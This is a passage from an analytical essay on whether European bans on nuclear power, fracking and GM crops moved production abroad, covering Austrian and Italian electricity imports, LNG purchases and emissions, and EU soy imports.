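Austria had no nuclear plant in either year, so the ban cannot explain the swing in net imports. But with Zwentendorf running, net imports could have been up to 4.9 TWh lower in each year. Some of the reactor's output would have replaced power from Austrian gas plants rather than imports. By 2025 it would have been over 45 years old and might have closed anyway.

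Germany supplied 47% of the electricity that entered Austria in 2025, Czechia 35% and Switzerland 13%. Germany no longer generates nuclear power, but reactors produce about 40% of Czech electricity and about a third of Swiss electricity. At those rates, roughly a fifth of Austria's gross imports were nuclear. Much of this electricity only passed through Austria, which exported 6.1 TWh to Slovenia, 4.9 TWh to Hungary and 1.8 TWh to Italy. If imported and domestic electricity mix evenly, about 5% of the electricity Austrians used came from reactors.

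### Refusing nuclear electricity on paper

Austrian law uses guarantees of origin to try to keep nuclear power out of customers' bills. A power station receives one of these certificates for every megawatt-hour it generates and can sell it separately from the electricity. Suppliers in Austria need a certificate for every megawatt-hour they deliver, according to the *Austrian electricity disclosure report* from the regulator, E-Control. Before 2015 they could sell electricity of unknown origin and label it with the average European mix, which included nuclear power. A 2013 amendment ended this. It also covered electricity delivered to pumped-storage plants, as Reinert (2014) explains in *Stromkennzeichnung im internationalen Kontext*. Otherwise an Alpine plant could have pumped water uphill with nuclear electricity at night and sold the output the next day as hydropower.

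The labels can give an odd picture of where electricity comes from. GEN-I is a Slovenian trader, and one of its owners holds Slovenia's half of the Krško nuclear plant. GEN-I's *Stromkennzeichnung 2025* reports no radioactive waste for its Austrian customers and lists certificates from eight countries, with almost half from the Netherlands.

Electricity flows over all available lines according to their resistance, regardless of who holds the certificates. A Norwegian dam can sell its certificates to a supplier in Vienna while its electricity runs a smelter in Norway and Czech power stations feed the lines that cross into Austria. IG Windkraft (2018), the Austrian wind industry's association, found that foreign certificates covered 26% of Austrian electricity, mostly from Nordic hydropower that was not delivered to Austria. It applied the EU's average nuclear share of 25.6% to this portion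 and concluded that about 6% of the country's electricity was nuclear. The wind industry has an interest in a high figure, but the estimate is close to the 5% for 2025.

Some suppliers, such as EVN, go further. Its *Stromkennzeichnung Versorgermix 2026* (2026) lists only Austrian certificates, all of which the company bought together with the electricity. This ties the label to real purchases, but it still covers a whole calendar year, so a dam's summer output can count towards electricity used on a January evening. APG's chief executive said that only imports and heavy use of gas plants had kept supply secure in the winter months.

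The certificates probably have almost no effect on how much nuclear power foreign plants produce, because the plants' owners can still sell the electricity at the market price if Austrian suppliers refuse the certificates. But the rules can steer a small extra payment towards renewable plants.

### Reactors just over the border

Austrians were protesting against foreign reactors before their 1978 referendum on Austria's own plant at Zwentendorf. In the early 1970s, about 20,000 people demonstrated in the western province of Vorarlberg against a plant that Swiss developers planned at Rüthi, a few kilometres from the Austrian town of Feldkirch. The developers never built it. In the referendum, 84.4% of voters in Vorarlberg rejected Zwentendorf.

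Foreign reactors later also became an argument for opening Zwentendorf. In the 1985 debate, the Social Democrat Franz Köck cited more than 350 reactors operating around the world as proof that the technology was safe. Opposition parties, however, pressed the government to object to plants near the border, according to Bayer, and the government negotiated an agreement with Czechoslovakia to share information about accidents.

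The worst dispute began in October 2000, when the Czech utility ČEZ started a reactor at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from Austria. Protesters blocked border crossings, and the two governments agreed on safety reviews and a hotline. In 2002 more than 900,000 Austrians signed a petition calling for Austria to veto Czech membership of the EU unless the plant closed. Austria did not use its veto, and Temelín is still running.

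The *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1999), a constitutional law, requires legislation to ensure proper compensation for nuclear damage in Austria and, where possible, to make that compensation enforceable against foreigners who cause the damage. The province of Upper Austria also tried to prevent such damage by asking an Austrian court for an injunction against the Temelín nuclear plant, but in 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not use its law in this way against a plant that the Czech authorities had licensed.

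Austria has had more success when it could use EU institutions. Austria and other western governments pressed for the closure of two old Soviet-designed reactors at Bohunice in Slovakia, which Slovakia shut down in 2006 and 2008 as a condition of joining the EU. In 2025, after Austria sued, the EU's highest court annulled the European Commission's approval of state aid for two new Hungarian reactors, though Hungary continued the project.

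Czechoslovakia had planned the Temelín nuclear plant for its own needs, so Austria's ban did not cause it to be built there. The ban removed the risk from one reactor close to Vienna but not from plants across the border.

### Italy's two referendums

Italy opened three nuclear plants in the 1960s and a fourth, much larger one at Caorso in 1978. One of the older plants had closed permanently before the Chernobyl accident. In a November 1987 referendum with 65% turnout, large majorities voted to repeal three provisions on nuclear power. One provision let a committee of ministers choose a plant site when a region failed to do so, and another paid municipalities to accept nuclear or coal plants. The third allowed Enel, the state electricity company, to take part in nuclear projects abroad.

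Italian governments treated the referendum result as a rejection of nuclear power, although none of the questions was about whether to close a reactor. By 1990 they had formally closed the remaining plants. They also converted two unfinished reactors at Montalto di Castro, north of Rome, into a large oil and gas power station.

Silvio Berlusconi's government later tried to return to nuclear power, and Enel and France's EDF planned at least four reactors. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, about 94% of voters voted to repeal the legislation. Nobody had started building, so Italy had no existing output to replace after this second vote.

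### Why Italy imports so much

Italy's net imports had risen sharply before the first referendum, as these rounded figures show.

| Year | Net imports (TWh) | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 6 | 3% |
| 1986 | 22 | 11% |
| 1990 | 35 | 15% |
| 2010 | 44 | 13% |
| 2020 | 32 | 11% |
| 2024 | 51 | 16% |

Most of the increase in Italy's electricity imports between 1980 and 1986 came while its own reactors were running. France was finishing dozens of reactors ordered after the 1973 oil crisis and had cheap electricity to sell, while Italy was burning a lot of expensive oil.

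Italy lost about 9 TWh of electricity generation a year by closing its reactors. Between 1986 and 1990, net imports rose by 13 TWh, but output from fossil-fuel plants rose by roughly 40 TWh, because demand was growing and 1990 was a poor year for hydropower. These plants burned mostly oil at first. By 2010, gas supplied about half of Italy's electricity generation.

Even if imports had replaced all the lost nuclear output, the closures would account for less than a fifth of net imports in 2024. The two Montalto reactors could have produced about 14 TWh a year, which would bring the total with the closed plants to 23 TWh, less than half of net imports that year. Italy had once planned many more reactors, but local opposition had stalled most of them long before 1987.

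The true effect on imports was probably well below these upper limits. Electricity was so much cheaper in France than in Italy that the lines over the Alps ran close to capacity for much of the 1990s and 2000s. Whenever they were full, Italian oil and gas plants had to replace the closed reactors' output. With a few more reactors, Italy would still have had high prices in most hours and bought French electricity. Giving up nuclear power therefore mainly increased the use of fossil fuels in Italy.

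Relying on imports also carried a risk. One night in September 2003, when imports were meeting about a quarter of Italy's demand, a fault on a Swiss line set off a chain of failures that blacked out almost the whole country.

France and Switzerland supply most of Italy's imported electricity, with Slovenia a distant third. Reactors generate about two thirds of France's electricity and about a third of Switzerland's and Slovenia's. If France and Switzerland each provided 40% of the imports and Slovenia 10%, a little over two fifths of the imported electricity would be nuclear. That would have met about 7% of Italian demand in 2024, a larger share than Italy's own reactors supplied in 1986.

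### Italian engineers and Enel's foreign reactors

When Italians voted in 1987 against Enel's nuclear projects abroad, the company already owned a third of Superphénix, a French fast reactor that had started up in 1986. A 2004 energy law allowed joint ventures with foreign nuclear companies again. In 2006 Enel bought 66% of Slovakia's main power company, and it then took over Endesa, which part-owns several Spanish reactors.

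Most of these reactors had been running for years, so Enel's purchases changed who owned them without adding nuclear output. The exception was Mochovce in Slovakia, where Enel resumed work on two reactors left unfinished since the early 1990s. The first began supplying the grid in 2023. But ČEZ had also bid for the Slovak company and might well have completed the reactors if it had won. Enel has been selling its stake in stages under a 2015 agreement.

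Ansaldo, Italy's main reactor builder, helped to build Romania's Cernavodă plant, whose first unit opened in 1996 and second in 2007. Ansaldo had been involved there since the early 1980s, so it did not go abroad because of the referendum, but foreign work mattered more once it had no orders at home. Many of the remaining specialists worked on dismantling the Italian plants. In Austria, Zwentendorf's trained staff found jobs elsewhere in the energy industry or in Germany's nuclear sector. The engineers who moved to Germany are the clearest example of something that left Austria because of the 1978 vote.

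### Italy's planned return

The Italian Senate gave final approval to a new nuclear law on 23 September 2026, by 81 votes to 51 with 7 abstentions. The law does not authorise any plant or name any site (Pagella Politica, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*, 2026). Parliament set only general principles and left the government to write the detailed rules on licensing, safety and waste. The law took effect on 15 October, and the rules are due a year later, in October 2027.

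The energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, wanted to present drafts by the end of 2026. On 27 November he promised them in "about ten days", according to Teleborsa's *Nucleare, Pichetto* (2026). On 2 December he told parliament that officials were still completing the main drafts and would start the approval process that month, as ANSA's *Nucleare* reported.

The government hopes to have the first plants around 2033 or 2034 and favours small modular reactors, according to San Marino RTV's *Nucleare, via libera definitivo del Senato*. Pichetto Fratin has cited expert forecasts that electricity production will start in the second half of the 2030s, MeteoWeb's *Nucleare in Italia, Pichetto Fratin accelera* (2026) reported. Opposition senators objected that the law would not lower energy costs in the near term and raised concerns about waste, safety and how much say local communities would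 have, according to Adnkronos' *Nucleare, approvato definitivamente dal Senato il Ddl delega al Governo*.

Italy's national energy plan estimates that nuclear power could meet 11% to 22% of electricity demand by 2050, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Return Of Sustainable Nuclear Power* (2026). Net imports supplied 16% in 2024, which is within that range, but new reactors would not necessarily replace imports. If French electricity is still cheaper than Italian gas power, Italy will have reason to keep buying it, and the new reactors will mostly replace gas.

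## Fracking bans and imported gas

Gas plants replaced some of the lost nuclear output in Germany and Italy, and most of the gas they burned came from abroad. Several European governments have also banned fracking, the method that made the United States the world's largest gas producer. Fracking cracks rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. In shale, a dense rock that holds its gas tightly, companies usually drill sideways for a kilometre or more and crack the rock one section at a time.

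| Country | Date | What the restriction covers |
|---|---|---|
| France | July 2011 | All fracking for oil and gas |
| Bulgaria | January 2012 | All fracking for oil and gas |
| Germany | Since February 2017 | Fracking in shale, clay, marl and coal seams, apart from up to four test wells |
| Ireland | July 2017 | All onshore fracking |
| England | November 2019 | High-volume fracking (a moratorium, lifted for five weeks in 2022) |
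| Spain | May 2021 | New fracking permits, along with other new oil and gas permits |

The German ban still allows companies to frack sandstone, as they have since the 1960s. Nobody has applied to drill any of the four permitted test wells, and the government's advisory commission, the Expertenkommission Fracking (2026), expects no applications. The lack of applications isn't good evidence that the rock is poor, because a company that found gas would still have no right to produce it commercially, and Lower Saxony, the state with the greatest expected potential, opposed test drilling, according to the industry association BVEG's *Fracking in Deutschland*.

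### Britain's moratorium

The British government stopped approving fracking in England after a magnitude 2.9 tremor in August 2019 near Blackpool, where the company Cuadrilla was testing a shale well. Prime Minister Liz Truss lifted the moratorium on 22 September 2022, during a gas crisis. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored it about five weeks later, before any company had resumed fracking.

Ministers can lift this moratorium without a new law, as Truss showed. In June the energy minister told Parliament that it still applied to existing licences and that the rest of the UK had similar restrictions (Whitehead 2026, *Fracking*). On 4 November 2026 the government introduced a bill to end new oil and gas licences, which would effectively ban fracking, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026). Parliament has not yet passed it. Northern Ireland's Assembly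 has approved its own bill to end onshore licensing, as The Journal's *‘Important milestone’ as Northern Ireland moves closer to fracking ban* reported.

The English moratorium covers only high-volume fracking. Ministers were keeping their policy on smaller operations under review in January 2026, according to the UK Government's *Government revised response* (2026). In June the operator of an East Yorkshire site said it might start a lower-volume frack that autumn, as Hayhurst (2026) reported. But the industry has shrunk, and companies have given up all but 10 of the 88 onshore licences the government offered in 2016, according to DrillOrDrop's *Government ban on new onshore oil and gas licences* (2025).

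### From Russian pipelines to American ships

Output from Europe's older, conventional gas fields was falling long before most of these bans. Britain has been a net importer of gas since 2004, fifteen years before the English moratorium, and its output in 2025 was the lowest since 1973, according to news.at's *London will neue Öl- und Gasfelder in der Nordsee verbieten*. France's main field, at Lacq, was almost empty by 2011. German fields produced 44 TWh in 2022, about 5% of the 847 TWh the country used, according to the academies' energy project ESYS. The Netherlands, once a large exporter, closed its Groningen field because extraction was causing earthquakes.

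Russia supplied much of the difference by pipeline until 2022. The EU's imports of Russian gas then fell by 75% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures from the research institute IEEFA in LNG Industry's *IEEFA*. Over the same period, imports of American liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is cooled for shipping, rose from 21 to about 81 billion cubic metres (bcm) a year. Rigzone's *LNG Made Up 45 Percent of EU Gas Imports in 2025* reports a slightly lower European Commission figure for 2025 of 76 bcm, or 57.9% of the EU's LNG imports. The EU still bought 36 bcm from Russia that year, half of it as LNG. If that was a quarter of the 2021 level, imports of Russian gas had fallen by about 108 bcm. The extra American LNG replaced roughly half of that, and Europeans also used less gas.

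The American share of Europe's LNG imports has since grown, reaching 63% in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEFA figures cited in TradingPedia's *Europe Shifts Gas Risk From Russia to U.S. LNG* (2026). IEEFA expects it to be about two thirds for the whole year.

About 80% of American gas comes from fracking shale and similar rock, according to BVEG. If exports have the same mix, around 61 bcm of the gas the EU bought from the US in 2025 was fracked, or 18% of all the gas the EU consumed. European countries that refuse to frack are therefore large customers for fracked gas.

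SEFE, a company owned by the German government and formerly the German arm of Russia's Gazprom, has agreed to buy 2 million tonnes of Argentine LNG a year for eight years from late 2027. Most of the gas will come from the Vaca Muerta shale, and the contract takes up more than 80% of the capacity of the first export vessel, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Argentina’s first long-term LNG export contract* (2026). A buyer that large probably helps new wells get drilled. However, SEFE takes ownership of the cargoes at the Argentine port and can send them anywhere, so some of the gas may not reach Germany.

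Ireland went further than its neighbours and tried to keep out fracked gas as well as fracking. For this reason, its government said in 2021 that no LNG terminal should go ahead until it had finished a review of energy security. Ireland kept buying most of its gas through pipelines from Britain, which imports American LNG. In 2025 the government approved plans for a floating LNG terminal as an emergency reserve.

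### Engie's contract in Texas

In 2020 the French energy company Engie was negotiating a 20-year contract to buy LNG from Rio Grande, a terminal that the American company NextDecade planned to build in Texas. Press reports valued the deal at about $7 billion. The French state, which owned nearly a quarter of Engie, asked it to delay the deal, reportedly because of methane leaks from American gas fields. Engie ended the talks that November.

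In May 2022, less than three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Engie signed a 15-year contract with NextDecade for 1.75 million tonnes (about 2.4 bcm) a year from the same terminal. NextDecade had advertised plans to capture carbon dioxide at the site but withdrew its application for the capture project in 2024.

Engie's withdrawal may have delayed the terminal, since lenders wanted long-term buyers before they financed it. NextDecade went ahead in July 2023, once it had signed enough customers. One was another French company, TotalEnergies, which agreed to take 5.4 million tonnes a year and bought a stake in the project.

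TotalEnergies, then called Total, bought a share of a Texan shale field in 2009, when fracking was still legal in France. It lost a shale permit in southern France after the 2011 ban, and in 2014 it bought into shale licences in England. Because the company was already expanding into foreign shale before the ban, the ban can explain at most some of what it did afterwards.

France still imports Russian gas as well as American. In the first quarter of 2026 it imported more Russian LNG than any other European country, and Russian cargoes made up 35% of its LNG, according to TradingPedia.

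### Whether the bans kept any gas in the ground

The rise in imports of American gas after 2022 followed the loss of Russian gas, so it would have happened with or without the fracking bans. If drilling would have been profitable, the bans may have made the shortfall larger by preventing wells that would otherwise have been producing by then.

Poland is the best available comparison because its government badly wanted shale gas, partly to escape dependence on Russia. In 2011 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated that Poland had 5.3 trillion cubic metres of recoverable shale gas, more than 300 years of Polish consumption. A year later the Polish Geological Institute put the likely range at 346 to 768 billion cubic metres, at most about a seventh of the EIA's estimate. Companies drilled around 70 exploratory wells. One of the most promising, near Lębork, was producing about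 8,000 cubic metres a day in 2013. Good American shale wells commonly start at well over 100,000. ExxonMobil left in 2012, Chevron and ConocoPhillips left in 2015, and nobody has produced Polish shale gas commercially.

Exploration failed elsewhere too. Shell gave up in southern Sweden in 2011, and Total abandoned a Danish well in 2015 because the gas-bearing layer was too thin. Chevron left Romania the same year.

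Supporters of fracking can reply that 70 wells is a small sample. Drillers worked on the Barnett shale in Texas for almost two decades before it became profitable, and companies in Poland also complained about slow permits and uncertain taxes. Shale varies from place to place, so failure near Gdańsk doesn't prove that wells near Paris or Hanover would have failed. Still, Poland's results are a good reason to distrust large estimates for countries where hardly anyone has drilled. In 2013 the EIA estimated that France had 3.9 trillion cubic metres of recoverable shale gas, only slightly less than its revised figure for Poland.

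British estimates have fallen even further. In 2013 the British Geological Survey (BGS) estimated that the shale under northern England held about 37.6 trillion cubic metres of gas, of which companies might recover a tenth. In 2019 researchers at the University of Nottingham and the BGS tested rock samples and estimated the total at about 4 trillion. A tenth of that would supply Britain for less than ten years.

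Cuadrilla's first horizontal well near Blackpool showed little about how much gas a fully fractured well could produce. It reached a steady flow of about 2,800 cubic metres a day in early 2019, enough for roughly a thousand British homes. But Cuadrilla had to pause whenever fracking caused a tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more, and it fully fractured only 2 of the 41 planned sections. The company claimed that a longer, fully fractured well might start at 85,000 to 227,000 cubic metres a day, but nobody has tested this. The site must return to farmland by the end of 2026, according to Hayhurst.

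Germany may have the strongest case for lost production, though it too rests on estimates:

- Advisers to the economy minister cited a range of 320 to 2,030 bcm of gas, according to dpa-AFX's *Iran-Krise* (2026).
- A study for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the pro-fracking Free Democrats, estimated that companies could recover 1,000 bcm and produce 20 bcm a year, about a quarter of German demand. Bayern Innovativ's *Study Sees Significant Potential in Fracking Gas* (2026) summarises it.
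- Karen Pittel of the ifo economic research institute thought fracking could cover 6% to 12% of German gas use, as the ifo Institute's *Fracking Currently Holds Only Limited Potential in Germany* (2023) reported. That would be roughly 5 to 10 bcm a year.

Pittel also expected the first gas to come five to nine years after planning began. If Germany had allowed shale fracking in 2017 instead of banning it, production would have started between 2022 and 2026 and then grown slowly. At 10 bcm a year, it would eventually have equalled most of the about 11 bcm of American LNG that Germany imported in 2025, but only about an eighth of what the whole EU bought from the US.

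Any gas that a ban did keep in the ground probably had a high displacement rate over the long run, because gas from different countries is nearly identical and exporters can build more terminals. In a crisis the rate is lower. LNG plants were already running close to capacity in 2022, so Europe got extra cargoes mostly by outbidding poorer buyers. Pakistan and Bangladesh ran short of gas and had blackouts. If European shale wells had been producing, more LNG could have gone to those countries.

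The bans were also meant to prevent tremors and polluted groundwater near European homes. In Britain, fracking had already caused tremors people could feel. The bans prevented these harms wherever companies would otherwise have drilled, regardless of what happened abroad. But some of the risk from producing the gas Europe now buys falls on people in Texas and Patagonia.

### Emissions from LNG and home-produced gas

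Burning a cubic metre of gas releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever it came from, but the emissions from delivering it differ. LNG plants use a lot of energy to cool gas to about −160°C, and ships burn more fuel on the voyage. The German academy acatech's *Fracking* points out that home-produced gas avoids both. Pipeline compressors also use energy, which matters little for gas from Norway but more for gas from Siberia.

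In 2013 David MacKay and Timothy Stone compared the options for the British government. Their figures include emissions from burning the gas and are in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour of heat.

| Source of gas | Emissions (g per kWh) |
|---|---|
| Conventional gas by pipeline | 199–207 |
| British shale gas | 200–253 |
| LNG | 233–270 |

At the midpoints, LNG causes about 11% more warming than home-produced shale gas, so a ban that leads only to LNG imports would raise total emissions if the displacement rate were above about 0.9. If the replacement gas came by pipeline from Norway, the ban would lower emissions even at a rate of 1. But Norwegian exports to the EU have stayed at around 90 bcm a year, so LNG is the more likely source of additional gas.

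In 2023 Britain's oil and gas regulator found that producing and delivering imported LNG caused almost four times the emissions of producing and delivering British North Sea gas. The difference is under a fifth when the comparison includes burning the gas, which causes most of the emissions from either fuel.

In 2024, Robert Howarth of Cornell University estimated emissions from American LNG at 160 grams per megajoule, or 576 grams per kilowatt-hour. That is more than twice the top of MacKay and Stone's range and a third above his figure for coal. Burning the gas accounts for about a third of the total, methane leaking from wells, pipelines and processing plants for 38%, and the tankers for 4% to 8%.

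Much of the disagreement comes from how much methane escapes and how many years of warming the analyst counts. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down within decades. Over 100 years, a tonne of methane has about 28 times the effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide, as in MacKay and Stone's approach. Over 20 years, the period behind Howarth's main result, it has about 80 times the effect. Burning a tonne of methane produces 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so leaks add the following to the warming from burning the gas:

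| Gas that leaks for each 100 units burned | Extra warming over 100 years | Extra warming over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29% |
| 3 | 31% | 87% |

Either period can be justified. Twenty years suits someone worried about warming in the next few decades, while a hundred gives more weight to carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. Howarth found that LNG was at least as bad as coal even over 100 years, so the choice of period doesn't explain the whole gap. Leak rates also vary greatly between American gas fields, and other researchers use lower rates than he does.

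A high leak rate would also count against European shale gas, since companies would extract it by the same method. European wells might leak less under stricter rules, but nobody has run enough of them to know. Acatech also objects that additional domestic gas could keep Germans using gas for longer, in which case some of its emissions would add to those from imports instead of replacing them.

### The gas shocks of 2022 and 2026

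Britain was the only country with fracking restrictions to loosen them after Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, and it reversed the change within weeks. Germany kept its ban and hired floating LNG terminals, the first of which opened at Wilhelmshaven in December 2022. A floating terminal can start operating within months, but a new shale industry would take years to develop.

In 2026, war in Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, affecting around 20% of the world's LNG supply, including cargoes from Qatar, according to TradingPedia. Europe bought more from the US and Russia. In March, four economists who advise Germany's economy minister, Katherina Reiche, proposed allowing fracking to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. In June, an ifo analysis found that production on a useful scale would need hundreds of wells and many years, and would not noticeably lower prices in the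 near future, according to osna.fm's *Ifo Analysis*.

The German coalition wants to extract more domestic gas, but known reserves would last only a few months, according to ntv's *Gasreserven in Deutschland reichen nur wenige Monate* (2026). In August, Waack reported in *Fossile Bohrungen* (2026) that the government says drilling would reduce dependence on imports but can't say by how much. The fracking ban remained in place.

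During the same crisis, the British government announced a bill in May to make its restrictions permanent, despite pressure over oil prices, which had nearly doubled in a month, according to City AM's *King's Speech*. Norway, by contrast, approved plans to reopen three gas fields that had been shut for decades. Britain's policy may not last, since the opposition party Reform UK has promised to bring back fracking, according to the BBC's *Labour plans new law to ban fracking permanently*.

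The EU is considering looser methane rules for imported gas. The current regulation was due to require importers to show from 2027 that foreign producers monitor their emissions to a standard comparable with the EU's own, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Fracking remains a taboo in Germany* (2026). Limits on the emissions themselves would follow in 2030. The German news report *Dröge kritisiert Abschwächung von EU-Klimaregeln* describes plans to postpone the methane rules for imported fuels by a year. A delay would make it easier for Europe to keep buying American gas during the shortage, but buyers would wait longer for reliable figures on how much methane leaks before the gas reaches them.

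## GM crops that Europe would not grow but kept importing

European governments that ban fracking still buy fracked gas, and most of them treat GM crops similarly. EU farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, on about 70,000 hectares, almost all in Spain. But the EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soymeal (the protein-rich part of the bean left after a mill removes the oil) each year. Nearly all of this soy comes from GM plants in the Americas, and EU livestock eat most of it.

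### Separate permission to plant and to import

A GM crop needs EU-wide approval before anyone may plant or sell it in the EU. In the 1990s the EU approved several, including MON810, the maize from the American company Monsanto that Spain still grows. Approvals stopped in October 1998, although no law required this. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Those rules took effect in April 2004. A month later the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a GM sweetcorn for import as food.

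The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had delayed approvals without justification and that six governments had banned EU-approved products without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops were safe, or on whether the EU could require approval at all. Approvals had already resumed, though slowly. Cohen (2007), in *Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report*, counted nine approvals since 1998 and more than 35 applications still waiting.

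Companies can apply to import a crop for food and animal feed without applying to have it planted. National governments usually fail to reach the required majority for or against a crop, so the Commission decides. It has regularly approved imports, including two maize products, a soybean and a rapeseed that it authorised or renewed on 16 December 2025 (Castaldi, 2025, *EU Commission Authorises and Renews Four GE Crops for Import*). Since 1998 it has approved only one crop for planting, a starch potato that the German company BASF withdrew within two years.

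Until 2015, a government that wanted to ban an approved crop from its fields had to claim new evidence of risk. Directive 2015/412 removed that requirement and created several ways to opt out, as CMS Law-Now (2015) explains:

- For crops that were already approved or awaiting a decision, governments had until 3 October 2015 to ask for an exclusion. They did not have to give reasons, and the company had 30 days to object.
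- For later applications, a government can ask for the same exclusion within 45 days of hearing about a possible approval.
- Once the EU has approved a crop, a government needs "compelling reasons" for a ban. These can include land-use planning or the effect on farm incomes, but they may not contradict the EU's own safety assessment.

Nineteen of the 28 EU member states asked to exclude MON810 from all or part of their territory, as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016) records, and Monsanto did not object. Belgium's request covered only Wallonia, and the UK's covered only Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to Down To Earth's *New GMO directive provides necessary legal framework to complex issue*.

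The directive was a compromise between countries that were sceptical of GM crops and those that were keener. According to The Conversation, it would let sceptical countries such as Austria and Italy refuse GM crops, and might let others such as Spain grow crops that the EU had not yet authorised. Austria and Italy got their bans, but Spain still has only one GM crop it can grow.

### Why so few farmers plant the legal maize

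MON810 maize produces a protein that kills corn borers, caterpillars that tunnel through the stalks. Farmers planted 70,317 hectares of it in 2024, 69,411 in Spain and 906 in Portugal, according to the French food safety agency ANSES. That was up from 48,225 hectares in 2023, but below the 102,000 hectares reported in Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), which was 1% of the EU's maize area. Nearly half of the Spanish area is in Aragon, according to the Ministerio de Agricultura, Pesca y Alimentación's *Estimación de la superficie total de variedades OMG cultivadas en España*.

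National bans explain only part of the low figure, since nine countries left planting legal throughout their territory and farmers in seven of them grow none. Corn borers do little damage in Sweden or Ireland, and farmers in Czechia, Slovakia and Romania tried MON810 and gave it up. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), found that Spanish growers are losing interest too. Food companies pay more for conventional maize to avoid a GM label, so only feed mills buy the GM crop. Seed companies also have little reason to keep supplying an outdated product to such a small market.

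The lack of other approved crops probably matters more than the opt-outs. A farmer whose main problem is weeds or drought has no GM crop to choose, even where planting is legal.

### Soy from the Americas

According to Fastmarkets' *EU annual imports of soybeans and meal fall by 6% and 4.5%*, the EU imported 14.5 million tonnes of soybeans and 16.5 million tonnes of soymeal in the 2021/22 season, with 58% of the soybeans coming from Brazil and 29% from the United States. The quantities have changed little since. Williams' *EU SOYBEAN IMPORTS SEEN AT 13.7M TONS IN 2026/27* cites a USDA forecast that the EU will harvest only 3 million tonnes of its own soybeans in 2026/27. Brazil supplied 50.5% of imported soymeal in the season to 29 March 2026, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Brazil’s share in soybean meal exports to the EU exceeded 50%*. Argentina is the other large supplier of meal.

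An older USDA *GAIN Report* estimated that at least 80% of the soy that EU mills crushed was GM. Later USDA reports put the GM share of soy imports at 90% to 95%. Guerrero estimates that non-GM meal makes up barely 2% of sales in Spain.

European rules require a label on GM feed but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate it, so shoppers rarely see that GM crops were used. A supermarket can refuse GM ingredients in its biscuits and still sell pork from pigs raised on GM soy.

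Maize importers had more choice of supplier. When American farmers began planting varieties that the EU had not approved, shipping their maize there became a legal risk because a cargo could contain traces of those varieties. US maize sales to Spain collapsed after 1998, and Spanish traders turned to Ukraine, Brazil and other EU countries. The restriction moved sales between foreign suppliers without necessarily raising their total output, so Ukraine's gain should not be counted as displacement from European farms. American maize has since returned in years when tariffs, prices and approvals allowed.

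Soy importers had no comparable alternative. In 2007 the Commission's agriculture department considered what would happen if the United States, Argentina and Brazil all planted a new GM soybean before the EU approved it. In the worst case, the EU would be short of 32 million tonnes, and extra European production could replace only about a fifth of that, according to ISAAA's *EU Faces Possible Collapse in GM Soy Imports in 2009/2010* (2007). Pork production could have fallen by about a third. ISAAA promotes GM crops, but the estimate came from the Commission. The Commission approved the soybean for import in December 2008.

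### Estimates of what Europe gave up

The best-known climate estimate is by Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim, in *Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation* (2022). They calculated that if European farmers had adopted existing GM crops as widely as American farmers, greenhouse gas emissions would be 33 million tonnes a year lower, equal to 7.5% of the emissions from EU agriculture. They took yield gains from field studies, applied them to European harvests and assumed that the extra output would reduce the need for farmland elsewhere. They then counted the carbon that the spared land could store. Most of the saving would therefore occur outside Europe, in forests and grassland that farmers would not need to plough.

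Such a calculation scales roughly with the yield gain it assumes, and yield gains vary widely. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Qaim combined 147 studies from around the world and found that GM crops raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries, where farmers often have few other ways to control pests, and larger for insect-resistant crops than for herbicide-tolerant ones. Manuel Gómez-Barbero and colleagues surveyed Spanish maize growers in 2002–2004 and found that yield gains from MON810 ranged from nothing to about 12%, depending on the province. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign in national data that GM crops had made American yields rise faster than before.

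These findings are compatible. A borer-resistant plant yields more in a field full of borers, but most fields aren't infested every year, and breeders were already raising yields by other means. An average gain well under 22% seems more plausible for Europe, and the climate benefit would be correspondingly smaller.

The assumption about land is also questionable. Higher yields reduce the land needed for a given harvest, but they also make farming more profitable, which encourages farmers to clear more land. The price of a globally traded crop usually falls as output grows, which weakens that incentive, so some of the land saving should remain. How much remains depends on where the extra output comes from. Higher yields in France put little pressure on French forests and may reduce clearing in Brazil, whereas a cheaper way to grow soy in Brazil could increase clearing there.

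The effect of GM crops on pesticide use depends on the trait. The Spanish growers of MON810 sprayed insecticide an average of 0.32 times a year, compared with 0.86 for growers of conventional maize. In a 2016 study of American farms, Edward Perry and colleagues found that growers of insect-resistant maize used 11% less insecticide than other maize growers, while growers of herbicide-tolerant soybeans used 28% more herbicide than other soybean growers. The American figures measure weight, and some herbicides are far more toxic than others, so they don't show how much harm the spraying did. Still, it is hard to argue from this evidence that Europe's restriction increased pesticide use for both kinds of crop.

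Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that EU farmers were losing between €443 million and €929 million a year in income because they could not grow GM maize, cotton, soybeans, rapeseed and sugar beet where these would help. The estimate may be too high, because farmers would have to sell some of the harvest to buyers who pay less for GM crops, as Spanish maize growers do now.

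### Whether Europe's refusal increased planting abroad

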